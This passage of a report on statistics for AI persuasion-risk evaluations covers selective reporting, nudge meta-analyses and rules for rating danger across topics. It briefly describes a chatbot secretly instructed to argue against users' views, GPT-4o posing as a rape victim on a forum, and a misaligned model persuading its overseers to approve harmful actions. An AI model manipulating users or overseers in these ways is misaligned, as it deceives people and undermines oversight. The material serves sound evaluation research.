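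A developer that can't afford a second trial can split the first one, choosing the top topics with half the participants and estimating their effects with the other half. This removes the bias but makes the choice of topics less reliable. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing a site with half the data reduced the average true benefit at the chosen site by more than 25%. In trials like the invented one, the true effect on the chosen topic would average 3.2 points instead of 3.7, and the developer would more often overlook its most dangerous topic.

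Cross-fitting wastes less data. The analyst divides the participants into several parts, uses all but one to choose and the remaining one to evaluate, then repeats this until every part has been used for evaluation. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach to find the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. A statistical model predicted each conversation's persuasive effect without using that conversation's result. The 15.9-point figure is the effect the researchers then measured in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The same method would work for topics, but with only 68 people per issue it would often pick the wrong ones.

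## Lessons from the replication crisis in persuasion research

In the 2010s, psychologists began systematically repeating published experiments on new people, and they often failed to get the original result. These failures became known as the replication crisis. The causes included unpublished trials, analyses chosen after seeing the data, and explanations fitted to chance patterns. All of these can happen inside a company's evaluation, where outsiders are even less likely to notice them.

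### The shrinking average effect of nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of such changes. Its corrected version covered 447 effects from 212 publications and had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). That would be about 11 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25.

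Mertens and colleagues also found that the least precise studies reported the largest effects, which is a warning sign. Selective publication produces this pattern because a small study needs a large estimate to be significant. If the true effect were always 1 point and journals printed only results that pass a one-sided 5% test, the small studies in print would, on average, report larger effects than the large ones.

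| Standard error | Estimate needed to pass | Trials that pass | Average published estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.3 | 13% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 26% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 64% | 1.3 |

Every published number is an honest result, but the small trials overstate the effect fourfold.

Two papers reanalysed the nudge data to correct for this. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) averaged over many models of how results might have gone missing, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections. The last column again assumes a standard deviation of 25.

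| Method | Average effect, in standard deviations | In points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.43 | 10.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 | 7.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| Maier and colleagues, all estimates | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Maier and colleagues, most precise estimate per study | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 | −0.3, 1.8 and 2.0 |

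If these were persuasion results and the danger threshold were 5 points, the choice of correction would decide the rating.

Mertens and colleagues had considered severe bias themselves, but they thought the pattern of results only partly supported it and kept their general conclusion that nudges work. Maier and colleagues replied that the link between effect size and standard error was severe by the usual guideline. But the title of Maier and colleagues' paper is stronger than their result. The full set of estimates fit an average effect of zero about as well as a non-zero one, and the most precise estimates alone favoured an effect by about three to one. The effects also varied so much that some nudges could work well even if the average were zero.

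Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, rejected both the original average and the corrected ones. The largest food effect, 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta after it began serving bigger portions. The smallest, −0.24, came from moving vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. Someone planning a food nudge would learn little from the average of those two effects. Simmons and colleagues also doubted that the corrections work, because one correction put the effect of every financial nudge at zero, including defaults, which are known to be powerful.

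Critics of the meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues cite a study of 46 teenagers that randomly assigned some of them to receive bedtime reminders by text message. The reminders had no significant effect on sleep overall, but they did among the 20 white participants (p = 0.028). The meta-analysis included only that subgroup's result. Mertens and colleagues told the critics that they had asked the original researchers for the other students' results and received no reply. A meta-analysis can therefore add its own selection even when the original study reported its overall null result.

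### Published trials against all trials

The best evidence on selective publication comes from comparing published trials with a nearly complete record of trials. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos collected all the trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test nudges for governments. These 126 trials included 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

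DellaVigna and Linos's model attributes about 70% of the gap between the published trials and the nudge units' trials to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges. The units' effect of 1.4 points is still clearly above zero, so nudges do work, but the effect is five-sixths smaller than the published trials suggested. DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the units' results. Most forecasters guessed too high, but people who worked with nudges for a living were almost exactly right, presumably because they had seen plenty of trials that never reached a journal.

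A system card is like a journal in some ways, because the developer chooses which results to include. The hypothetical developer could have tested twenty topics and published results for only twelve, and readers would not know.

Pilots create a less obvious form of the same problem. Developers usually try several prompts on small samples before the main trial. If five prompts are equally persuasive and each pilot has a standard error of 4 points, the best-looking prompt will on average appear 4.7 points more persuasive than it is. Choosing the strongest prompt this way is sensible in a danger test, but adding its pilot participants to the final estimate biases the result, as does reporting a pilot as a full trial only when it gives the result the team hoped for.

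### What a funnel plot can detect

The standard check for missing studies is a funnel plot, which shows each estimate against its standard error. If no studies are missing, precise studies cluster near the average and imprecise ones scatter evenly on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. Egger's test checks whether estimates rise with their standard errors, as they did in studies of nudges.

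Funnel plots and Egger's test both depend on studies of different sizes. In the invented set, every standard error is 2, so the funnel plot is a single row of twelve dots and Egger's test has no slope to estimate. If the developer had hidden eight topics, the row would have eight fewer dots, and neither method would detect the omission.

Trials of unequal size don't solve this. A developer might sensibly recruit more people for high-risk topics. If the AI is also more persuasive on those topics, the largest effects will have the smallest standard errors. That is the opposite of the usual warning sign, larger effects in smaller studies, and could cancel it out. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers health campaigns, also warns that the tests are often underpowered and can't settle whether publication bias exists. They're most useful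 for a large literature from many independent teams, and even there they show only that small studies differ from large ones, not why.

A full register of trials is better because it makes the gaps visible directly. The developer enters every trial before it starts, pilots included, with the topic, model version, prompt, outcomes and planned number of participants. It later adds the result, or the reason for stopping. If the register lists twenty topics and the report covers twelve, a reader knows that eight are missing and can work out how much they could matter. The twelve published estimates add up to 12 points, so if the other eight average u, the mean of all twenty is

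(12 + 8u)/20.

It reaches the 5-point threshold only if u is at least 11 points. That may be unlikely, but readers can now ask for the eight results.

A register should record each trial's estimated effect as a number. In *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) describe gaps even in the nudge units' records. For one nudge, the trial report stated only that the result wasn't significant, so they entered an effect of zero. For two others, they had to read the number off a chart. A company could also leave trials out of its register. An auditor could check for this by comparing the register with invoices from whoever supplied the participants, since a trial with 400 paid volunteers would usually generate one.

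### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign advertisements

Running the same experiment many times and reporting every result gives a very different impression from a literature of selected results. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reported all 59 experiments they ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign, testing 49 political advertisements with 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people one or two current campaign advertisements or, for comparison, a car insurance advertisement.

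The advertisements moved opinions of a candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. After removing chance error, the spread of effects across experiments was 0.07 points, or about 1.8 on the 0–100 scale. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly above zero. Effects hardly differed between attack and promotional advertisements, between swing states and other states, or between Democrats and Republicans.

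"Stable" here means that the effects stayed small in absolute terms. Their spread is larger than their average, so some advertisements may have been several times as effective as others, or slightly counterproductive. But a danger threshold set in points depends on absolute size, and very few of these advertisements would come near 5 points.

Coppock and colleagues imagined that journals had published only their significant results. Four experiments would have been published: a large backlash in early May, a large success in late October and two other backlashes that month. (The success was 0.43 scale points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which lists eight wrong numbers in the paper but no changes to its conclusions.) Theorists could have explained these four results by the tone of the advertisements or the events of the week. But 59 tests at the 5% level should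 produce about three significant results even if no advertisement has an effect.

These averages don't apply to chatbots, which have shifted people's views much more in survey experiments. The method still applies, and so does the caution about explaining a handful of large results.

### A story about the top three topics

The top three topics in any trial will have something in common, such as an upcoming vote, and a developer can easily turn that into a story about why the AI did well on them.

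Any explanation of why some topics scored highest will seem to fit the results. If the true effect is the same on every topic and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, the top three of twelve estimates will still beat the other nine by 3.1 points on average. That gap comes entirely from sorting the results, but it would be easily significant, at 2.4 standard errors of the difference, if the two groups had been chosen in advance.

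Communication researchers have spent decades looking for conditions under which one kind of message is reliably more persuasive than another. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to tell a story or whether to mention the opposing side. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The typical difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message was a correlation of about 0.10, or 0.2 standard deviations.

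They also calculated prediction intervals, first for each design choice overall and then under specific conditions, such as printed messages only. If the conditions explained when a choice works, the intervals should have become narrower and moved away from zero.

| Analysis | Averages calculated | Median correlation | Prediction intervals that include both directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 30 | 0.10 | 93% |
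| One condition specified | 93 | 0.07 | 97% |
| Two conditions specified | 214 | 0.06 | 99% |

Stories beat other formats on average, for example, but the prediction interval runs from −0.11 to 0.24, so the next campaign could easily do worse with a story. Only two of the 30 choices had an interval entirely above zero: giving more evidence instead of less, and using a sales technique that confuses people with odd wording before restating the offer.

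Splitting the studies by condition leaves fewer in each group, which widens the intervals, and not every meta-analysis had enough studies to split. The rise from 93% to 99% therefore doesn't mean that conditions make effects less predictable. But accounting for conditions didn't make effects as consistent as theorists had hoped. Chatbot research has a similar example. Instructing the model to use facts and evidence worked well in the 707-issue study but nearly halved GPT-5's effect in a later benchmark.

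Whether an effect counts as small also depends on the purpose. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is 5 points, which equals the invented danger threshold. O'Keefe and Hoeken caution that selective reporting may have inflated even these averages.

A developer that believes it can explain why the top three topics ranked highest can test that explanation by naming the feature it thinks is responsible, choosing new topics with and without that feature, and running the trial again. Until then, the report should present the explanation as a guess.

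### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

Selection can also happen within a single trial. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn argued in a 2011 paper on false positives in psychology that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present almost anything as significant. Without committing fraud, a researcher can measure several outcomes, recruit a few more people when the result is close or drop a condition that "didn't work", and each decision may look reasonable on its own.

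In a developer's evaluation, the most likely form is outcome switching, where the trial measures attitudes, certainty, willingness to share and willingness to donate, and the team decides afterwards which one is the main result. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between any two outcomes. In the second column, the AI has no advantage and the developer reports the outcome that makes it look most persuasive. In the third, the AI has a real advantage that any one test would detect 80% of the time, and the developer reports the outcome that makes it look least persuasive.

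| Outcomes to choose from | False alarm when reporting the highest | Missed effect when reporting the lowest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 9% | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 44% |

Dropping topics has similar effects. If the AI has no advantage on any topic and the analyst can discard the lowest of twelve as unrepresentative, the chance of a significant average rises from 5% to about 12%. Discarding the two lowest raises it to about 20%. Dropping a high topic can instead remove significance, as in the invented set, where removing only the referendum cuts the average from 1.0 to 0.5 points and raises its common-effect p-value from 0.042 to 0.18.

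Writing down the analysis in advance prevents most of this, as long as the developer also reports where it departed from the plan. A field experiment from November 2026 is an example of such reporting, and it also shows why a result can shrink even when nobody has hidden anything.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups:

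- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instructions.
- Another 632 people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

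The last group reproduces the usual persuasion trial inside the same study.

| Result | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Approximate effect on a 0–100 scale | 1 point | 12 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

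Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about the same effect as one campaign advertisement in the 2016 experiments. Selective publication can't explain the tenfold gap, because the same team measured both effects in the same group of recruits and published both.

Low exposure explains part of the gap. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen one, the researchers raised exposure by adding economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page.

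The researchers then estimated the effect on people who received a covert argument because of the instructions. Assignment to the covert group raised the share who heard at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached is roughly

0.034/0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations.

That is twice the overall effect but a fifth of the overt one. A passing remark is probably a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Some of the effect may also have faded before the survey. Making the arguments more often didn't seem to help, since people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded.

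The models could persuade people. In a test before launch, single conversations about basic income moved paid online volunteers' opinions by 0.56 or 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model. The effect in the main study was only 0.36, so even the effect of overt persuasion varied between studies.

Velez and colleagues disclose six departures from their registered plan, so readers can weigh each one. For instance, they added the home-page features midway and decided only afterwards how to turn the payment question into a yes-or-no vote, so the estimates of 1 and 21 percentage points are less firm than the main results. They also cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small. That saved money, but if researchers follow up only large effects, the evidence on how long persuasion lasts will come from an unrepresentative set of trials.

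### What the gap means for risk

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. A company that wanted larger effects would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and people would notice. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

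Felix Simon, who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, made a similar case two months earlier in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving, but a much smaller one than the laboratory results suggest.

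Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research group Forethought, also trusts real-world impressions more than experiments and places AI's overall persuasive ability between a typical person's and a typical professional's. But Linch says experiments might understate the danger because researchers can't ethically let a model lie freely. In the rating test from OpenAI's o1 card, contractors placed GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit debating forum. Researchers in Zurich then secretly released GPT-4o on the same forum, where it posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, and reached the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. The two percentiles measure different things, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of lying, but the comparison does show that laboratory tests can leave out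 methods a real manipulator would use.

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different threats in mind. The field experiment tested a scenario in which a company secretly uses a gentle instruction to steer a general-purpose assistant on one low-profile issue. It is weak evidence about a scammer who already has the victim's attention, or a campaign that pays people to chat. The overt estimate is more relevant to those threats.

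A small effect can also move the average voter more than a large one if it reaches more people. Suppose a covert instruction shifts the average user by 1 point and half of all voters use the chatbot. The average voter then moves by 0.5 points. An overt campaign that shifts people by 12 points but reaches only 2% of voters moves the average by 0.24 points. (The reach figures are invented.) Velez and colleagues acknowledge that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

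A developer should state the threat being assessed and report the effect of a conversation separately from the number of people likely to have one. The gap between laboratory and field results should not be used to discount every laboratory result. Dividing a 12-point result by ten because of one field experiment would make every rating depend on that experiment's topic and prompt.

### When the danger is false reassurance

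Academic journals rewarded large effects, and the remedies that came out of the replication crisis mostly lower estimates. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to report small effects, so any topics it leaves out are more likely to be those on which the AI was persuasive.

Removing the top three topics from the invented set turns an average advantage of 1.0 points into a disadvantage of 0.3. A bias correction designed for journals would not fix this and could lower the estimate further, because it assumes that the missing results were unimpressive.

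Small trials lead to exaggerated effects in a journal that prints only significant results, but in a safety evaluation they also make it easy to miss a real effect. With 50 people per group instead of 200, a trial would miss a true 5-point advantage over a human writer about 65% of the time, and the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. The nudge dispute shows how such a result turns into a stronger claim, since "no evidence" in a title sounds like evidence of no effect, even when the data are inconclusive.

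A low average can also hide strong effects on a few people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organization FAR.AI, notes that persuasion attempts that seem to fail may still influence vulnerable audiences who weren't tested. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 2% of people moved 50 points and the rest didn't move at all. In a group of 200, that 2% would be four people, too few to stand out from ordinary variation in answers.

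## Whether the average or the worst topics should set the rating

In the invented developer's results, the AI's average advantage of 1.0 point is well below the danger threshold of 5, but its advantage on the referendum may be above it. Statistics can't determine which result should decide the rating, because that depends on how persuasion would cause harm.

A developer could base the rating on the average across topics, base it on the worst topics, weight each topic by the harm it could do, or refuse to reduce the results to one number. Developers rarely say which they favour for persuasion, so readers often have to infer it from how they rate other risks.

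### The case for the average

The average suits a threat in which AI shifts many people slightly on many issues. One reason Akbulut and colleagues give for measuring effects too small to seriously hurt any participant is that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

An average is also hard to manipulate by leaving topics out. If the developer dropped the referendum, the average would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 points, and the model would be below the threshold either way. If the rating depended on the highest raw estimate, the same omission would lower that estimate from 6 to 5 points, and the model would no longer exceed the threshold. Random sampling from a population named in advance also stops the developer from padding the list with dull topics.

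A model with an advantage of 1 point on each of twelve topics has the same average as one with 12 points on a single topic and none on the rest, but only the second is much use to someone who wants to win a particular vote. The average is a fair measure of accidental influence, such as that of a chatbot with an unintended political slant, because the dangerous topic will seldom come up if people's conversations are spread evenly across all twelve. That reasoning fails when someone chooses the topic on purpose.

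### The case for the worst topics

People who misuse a model already have a cause or look for whatever works, rather than picking topics at random. The topics on which the model is most persuasive may therefore matter far more than the typical ones.

OpenAI (2023) reasoned similarly when it decided to act on a rise in any one of its four risk categories. Its reasons were that abilities in different areas don't necessarily improve at the same rate and that it wanted to err on the side of safety. Extending this argument from categories to topics is an inference, and the analogy is imperfect. OpenAI chose its categories because each could lead to a catastrophe, but not every policy question could.

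People may be easiest to persuade on a trivial topic. Suppose the AI beats a human writer by 12 points on the colour of recycling bins and by 1 point on every other topic. A rule based on the worst topic would rate the model dangerous because of its result on recycling bins alone.

The largest effect also grows with the number of topics, even if every effect is measured perfectly. With the average and spread of the invented set, the largest true effect would average 4.6 points among twelve topics and 6.0 among fifty. The same model would therefore tend to fall below the threshold in a trial of twelve topics and above it in a trial of fifty. A fixed percentile avoids this problem. The 90th percentile of the fitted distribution is 3.8 points, however many topics the developer tests.

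A third difficulty is the burden of proof. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that it applies safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. Suppose a developer applied that rule to every topic and used one-sided 95% bounds. With a standard error of 2, it could rule out a true effect of 5 points only when the estimate was below about 1.7. Five of the twelve invented topics would fail. A model with no advantage on any topic would still fail on at least one of the twelve about 93% of the time. Quadrupling the number of participants would cut that to less than 1%, so a strict rule for the worst topics is workable only with large trials or a short list of topics.

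Defenders of the worst-topic rule can limit the list to topics on which persuasion could do serious harm. Google's manipulation level similarly refers to identified high-stakes contexts. This would exclude topics like recycling bins, but it would in effect give every topic a harm weight of either one or zero.

### Whether one success is enough

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests seem to offer a precedent for judging a model by its best result. The company gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Counting any success makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can often try again with little effort and will know when an attempt has worked.

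The same logic doesn't apply to persuasion topics, because a campaign that fails to move voters on a referendum can't meet its goal by changing their minds about recycling bins instead. Solving a hacking challenge also directly demonstrates an ability, whereas a high estimate for one topic may be due to chance.

Google DeepMind also took the best attempt at each challenge and then looked across challenges, rather than rating the whole model on one solved challenge. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the original set, which put it above the alert threshold. But it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate complete attacks, so the company concluded that it was below the critical level. The stated aim of the tests was to estimate how much the model would reduce attackers' costs on average.

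The closest equivalent in persuasion is to use the most persuasive prompt on each topic and then summarize the results across topics. This is appropriate if a misuser could find the best prompt. Similarly, when Google DeepMind tests AI research ability, it gives a model 16 attempts at each task and normally counts the best score, but it uses the mean on one task where the model can't see its scores and so couldn't choose its best attempt. By the same reasoning, the best prompt is appropriate for a national campaign that can run its own trials, while a lone propagandist who can't measure results would get something closer to the average prompt.

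METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) requires more than one success for a model to reach its first hacking tier. The model must solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. The tier for AI research is similar. For manipulation, the August version says developers should define a measurable tier but leaves the definition blank. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the framework as a template for developers, not as its own recommendations.

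### Weighting topics by harm

A harm-weighted average gives the referendum more weight than the bins but still counts both. It also has the clearest support in published documents. AIGI (2025), a research group at Oxford, suggests that risk tiers could classify AI systems by expected harm. Google DeepMind says its updated process looks more directly at additional expected real-world harm, instead of mainly at capability in isolation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, commits companies to estimating the probability and severity of harm. None of them describes how to weight persuasion topics, so applying the idea here is an inference.

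The weights can change the result a great deal. Suppose the developer gives two of the twelve topics four times the weight of the others, so that the weights add up to 18. If these are the two topics with the highest estimates, the average is

(4 × 6 + 4 × 5 + 1)/18 = 2.5 points,

where the 1 is the sum of the other ten estimates. If they are the two lowest, it is

(4 × (−3) + 4 × (−3) + 18)/18 = −0.3 points.

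An analyst who chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore make the AI look clearly better than human writers or slightly worse, so the developer has to set the weights before the trial. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a similar requirement for thresholds in the EU code: companies must decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

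Setting weights early doesn't make them correct. People can reasonably disagree about whether a pension reform matters four times as much as a road charge, or ten times. But the developer can calculate how much the disagreement matters. If the top two topics have weight w and the others have weight 1, the average reaches the danger threshold when

(11w + 1)/(2w + 10) = 5, so w = 49.

Experts who disagree over whether the weight should be 4 or 10 would still agree that the model is below the threshold on this measure. With the shrunken estimates of 3.8 and 3.2 points for these topics, no weight would raise the model to the threshold.

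In a weighted average, weak persuasion on one topic can still offset strong persuasion on another. If the AI argues badly about school uniforms, its score falls, even though it is no less able to sway a referendum. To avoid this, the developer has to convert each effect into an estimate of harm before averaging.

### When the average is enough

Suppose persuasion does no harm until the AI's advantage exceeds 3 points (an invented threshold), and that harm then rises in proportion to the excess. The average advantage in the invented set is 1.0, and an advantage of that size does no harm. But the average harm is above zero, because the advantage exceeds 3 points on some topics.

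Under the fitted bell curve, with an average of 1 and a between-topic spread (τ) of 2.2, about 18% of topics lie above 3 points. To find the average excess over all topics, first express the distance from the average to the starting level in units of τ:

z = (3 − 1)/2.2 = 0.90.

Then

average excess = τ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))] = 2.2 × (0.265 − 0.90 × 0.183) = 0.22 points.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. The figure of 0.22 points is an average over all topics, including the 82% that do no harm. Among the topics above 3, the average excess is about 1.2 points.

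The result depends heavily on τ, and twelve topics are too few to estimate τ precisely. The average advantage is 1 point in every row of this table, and the values of τ cover the range compatible with the invented results.

| τ | Harm at the average effect | Topics above 3 points | Average excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 18% | 0.22 points |
| 4.7 | 0 | 34% | 1.04 points |

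By Jensen's inequality, if harm accelerates as the persuasive effect grows, the average harm across topics is at least as large as the harm at the average effect, and usually larger. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if harm is proportional to the effect throughout, with negative effects counting as benefits. In that case, the developer can use the average effect and ignore the spread between topics.

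Proportionality is a poor assumption for severe harms. OpenAI's 2026 definition of systemic risk, for example, includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A thousand small incidents wouldn't meet that definition, even if together they caused more deaths or greater losses.

An analyst can also go wrong by calculating the excess from the individual topic estimates. The top three raw estimates exceed the 3-point threshold by 3, 2 and 1 points, so the average excess over the twelve topics is 6/12 = 0.5. That is more than twice the fitted value, because chance error pushes some estimates above the threshold. The shrunken estimates give only 0.08, because they leave out the remaining uncertainty about each topic. The fitted distribution avoids both errors if its shape is about right.

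Harm doesn't always accelerate as persuasion increases. Once a persuader has won enough votes to flip a referendum, winning more adds little harm. If harm is all or nothing, the share of topics where the effect exceeds the critical level is a better measure than the average excess.

A general formula covers all these cases:

expected harm = Σ pⱼ × hⱼ(θⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability that someone uses the model to persuade people on topic j, θⱼ is the true effect, and hⱼ is the harm that an effect of that size would do. The plain average is the right summary if all topics are equally likely and equally important, and harm is proportional to the effect. The worst-topic rule assumes a misuser who is certain to choose the most harmful topic. Most real threats lie somewhere in between, since misusers care about what they want to achieve as well as where the model is strongest.

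### Profiles instead of a score

Akbulut and colleagues say their method gives a profile of a model's manipulation instead of "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". Their finding that effects differed between finance, policy and health supports this approach. Linch describes persuasion as a loose family of abilities, which includes building relationships and capturing attention as well as changing beliefs in conversation, but still gives AI an overall level. Thinking of persuasion as many abilities therefore doesn't rule out a summary.

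A profile still has to lead to a decision about release. The EU code allows a company to express its risk estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so a profile is permitted as analysis. But the company must also determine whether the risk is acceptable, and can release the model only if it is. For manipulation, one of four risks the code specifies, companies must define measurable tiers based on capability. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation, but it is only a summary, so the full version may include them.

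Google DeepMind combined several outcomes into one rating when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. In a study of 610 people in the UK, the model beat static cards on most measures of belief and behaviour, but it wasn't significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reported that the results were not near its alert thresholds and that the model had not reached the critical level. It didn't publish the thresholds or explain how it combined the measures, so readers can't tell whether an unusually large effect on one measure would have changed the rating. A commentary on the company's current policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, argues more broadly that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A profile leaves even more room for such judgement unless the developer publishes its rule for turning the profile into a decision.

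One rule gives each domain its own threshold and its own consequence. If a model exceeds the threshold in finance but not in policy, the developer could release it with extra monitoring of conversations about investments. This preserves the differences between domains and avoids restricting harmless uses. It works only while the developer controls access, because people who download a model's weights can remove domain-specific safeguards. For a model with downloadable weights, the most dangerous domain has to set the rating, which is the worst-topic rule applied to domains.

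### Matching the measure to the threat

The EU code defines harmful manipulation as distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". An average can work well for threats to large populations but is nearly useless for threats to high-stakes decision-makers. The table matches four threats to suitable measures, based on how each threat would cause harm rather than on any developer's policy.

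| Threat | Who chooses the topic | Most useful measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National campaign | The ballot or the party's programme | Effect on the named vote, or average over the party's issues, multiplied by reach |
| Fraud | The scammer | Strongest effect among financial pitches, measured in payments |
| Recruitment to violence | The recruiter | Willingness of the model to help, plus effects on the closest testable topics |
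| Model influencing its overseers | The model | Chance of at least one harmful approval |

OpenAI's definition of manipulation focuses on the first threat, since its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Google also seems to have large-scale misuse in mind when it advises against very costly security for models at its manipulation level, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, disagrees that society could defend itself against the strongest models. It argues that no society-wide response could deal with a model that met OpenAI's old critical level, and that OpenAI should have kept responsibility for the high level too.

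The worst-topic rule fits fraud best, because a scammer doesn't care which pitch works. Fraud also needs a different outcome measure from average attitude change. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI persuades 1% of the people it contacts to send £5,000 each. The average attitude would barely move, but a million contacts would produce 10,000 victims and £50 million in losses. Testers would need to look for the most effective pitches, and the available evidence has gaps. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, didn't study companionship or romance, which are common settings for scams.

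Researchers can't ethically measure how well a model recruits people to violence, but they can measure how often it gives harmful responses. Outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Like an average effect, an overall rate can hide a bad result on one topic. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 75 harmful responses, and if they all came from one type of request, a recruiter who discovered it could reliably get help.

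When a model tries to influence its own overseers, the risk is misalignment rather than misuse. Google DeepMind's report lists sabotaging decisions as one of three ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm. The relevant ability is persuading a small number of staff on questions such as whether a safety check is necessary. A model's average persuasiveness on political issues, measured in a sample of the public, provides little evidence of this ability.

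The reasoning behind the hacking tests applies better here, because the model can try repeatedly and one success may be enough. If each attempt has a 1% chance of winning a harmful approval and nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. But staff can report suspicious arguments. If they catch and report 5% of attempts, and the first report stops any further attempts, the model's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%. A test of this threat should therefore measure both how often the model succeeds and how often people notice that it is trying to influence them.

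## Writing and applying the decision rule

A developer that has chosen a measure still needs a rule for how much evidence is enough and what happens when there is too little. On two of the twelve invented topics, the AI's estimated advantage is 2 points with a standard error of 2, which isn't significantly above zero (p = 0.16). But the 95% upper limit is 2 + 1.645 × 2 = 5.3 points, above the danger threshold of 5. The developer could therefore truthfully report no significant difference from a human writer on these topics without having ruled out a dangerous advantage.

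### What the Gemini 3 Pro comparison could detect

In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the study's 610 participants, 421 talked to a chatbot that had been told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read static cards.

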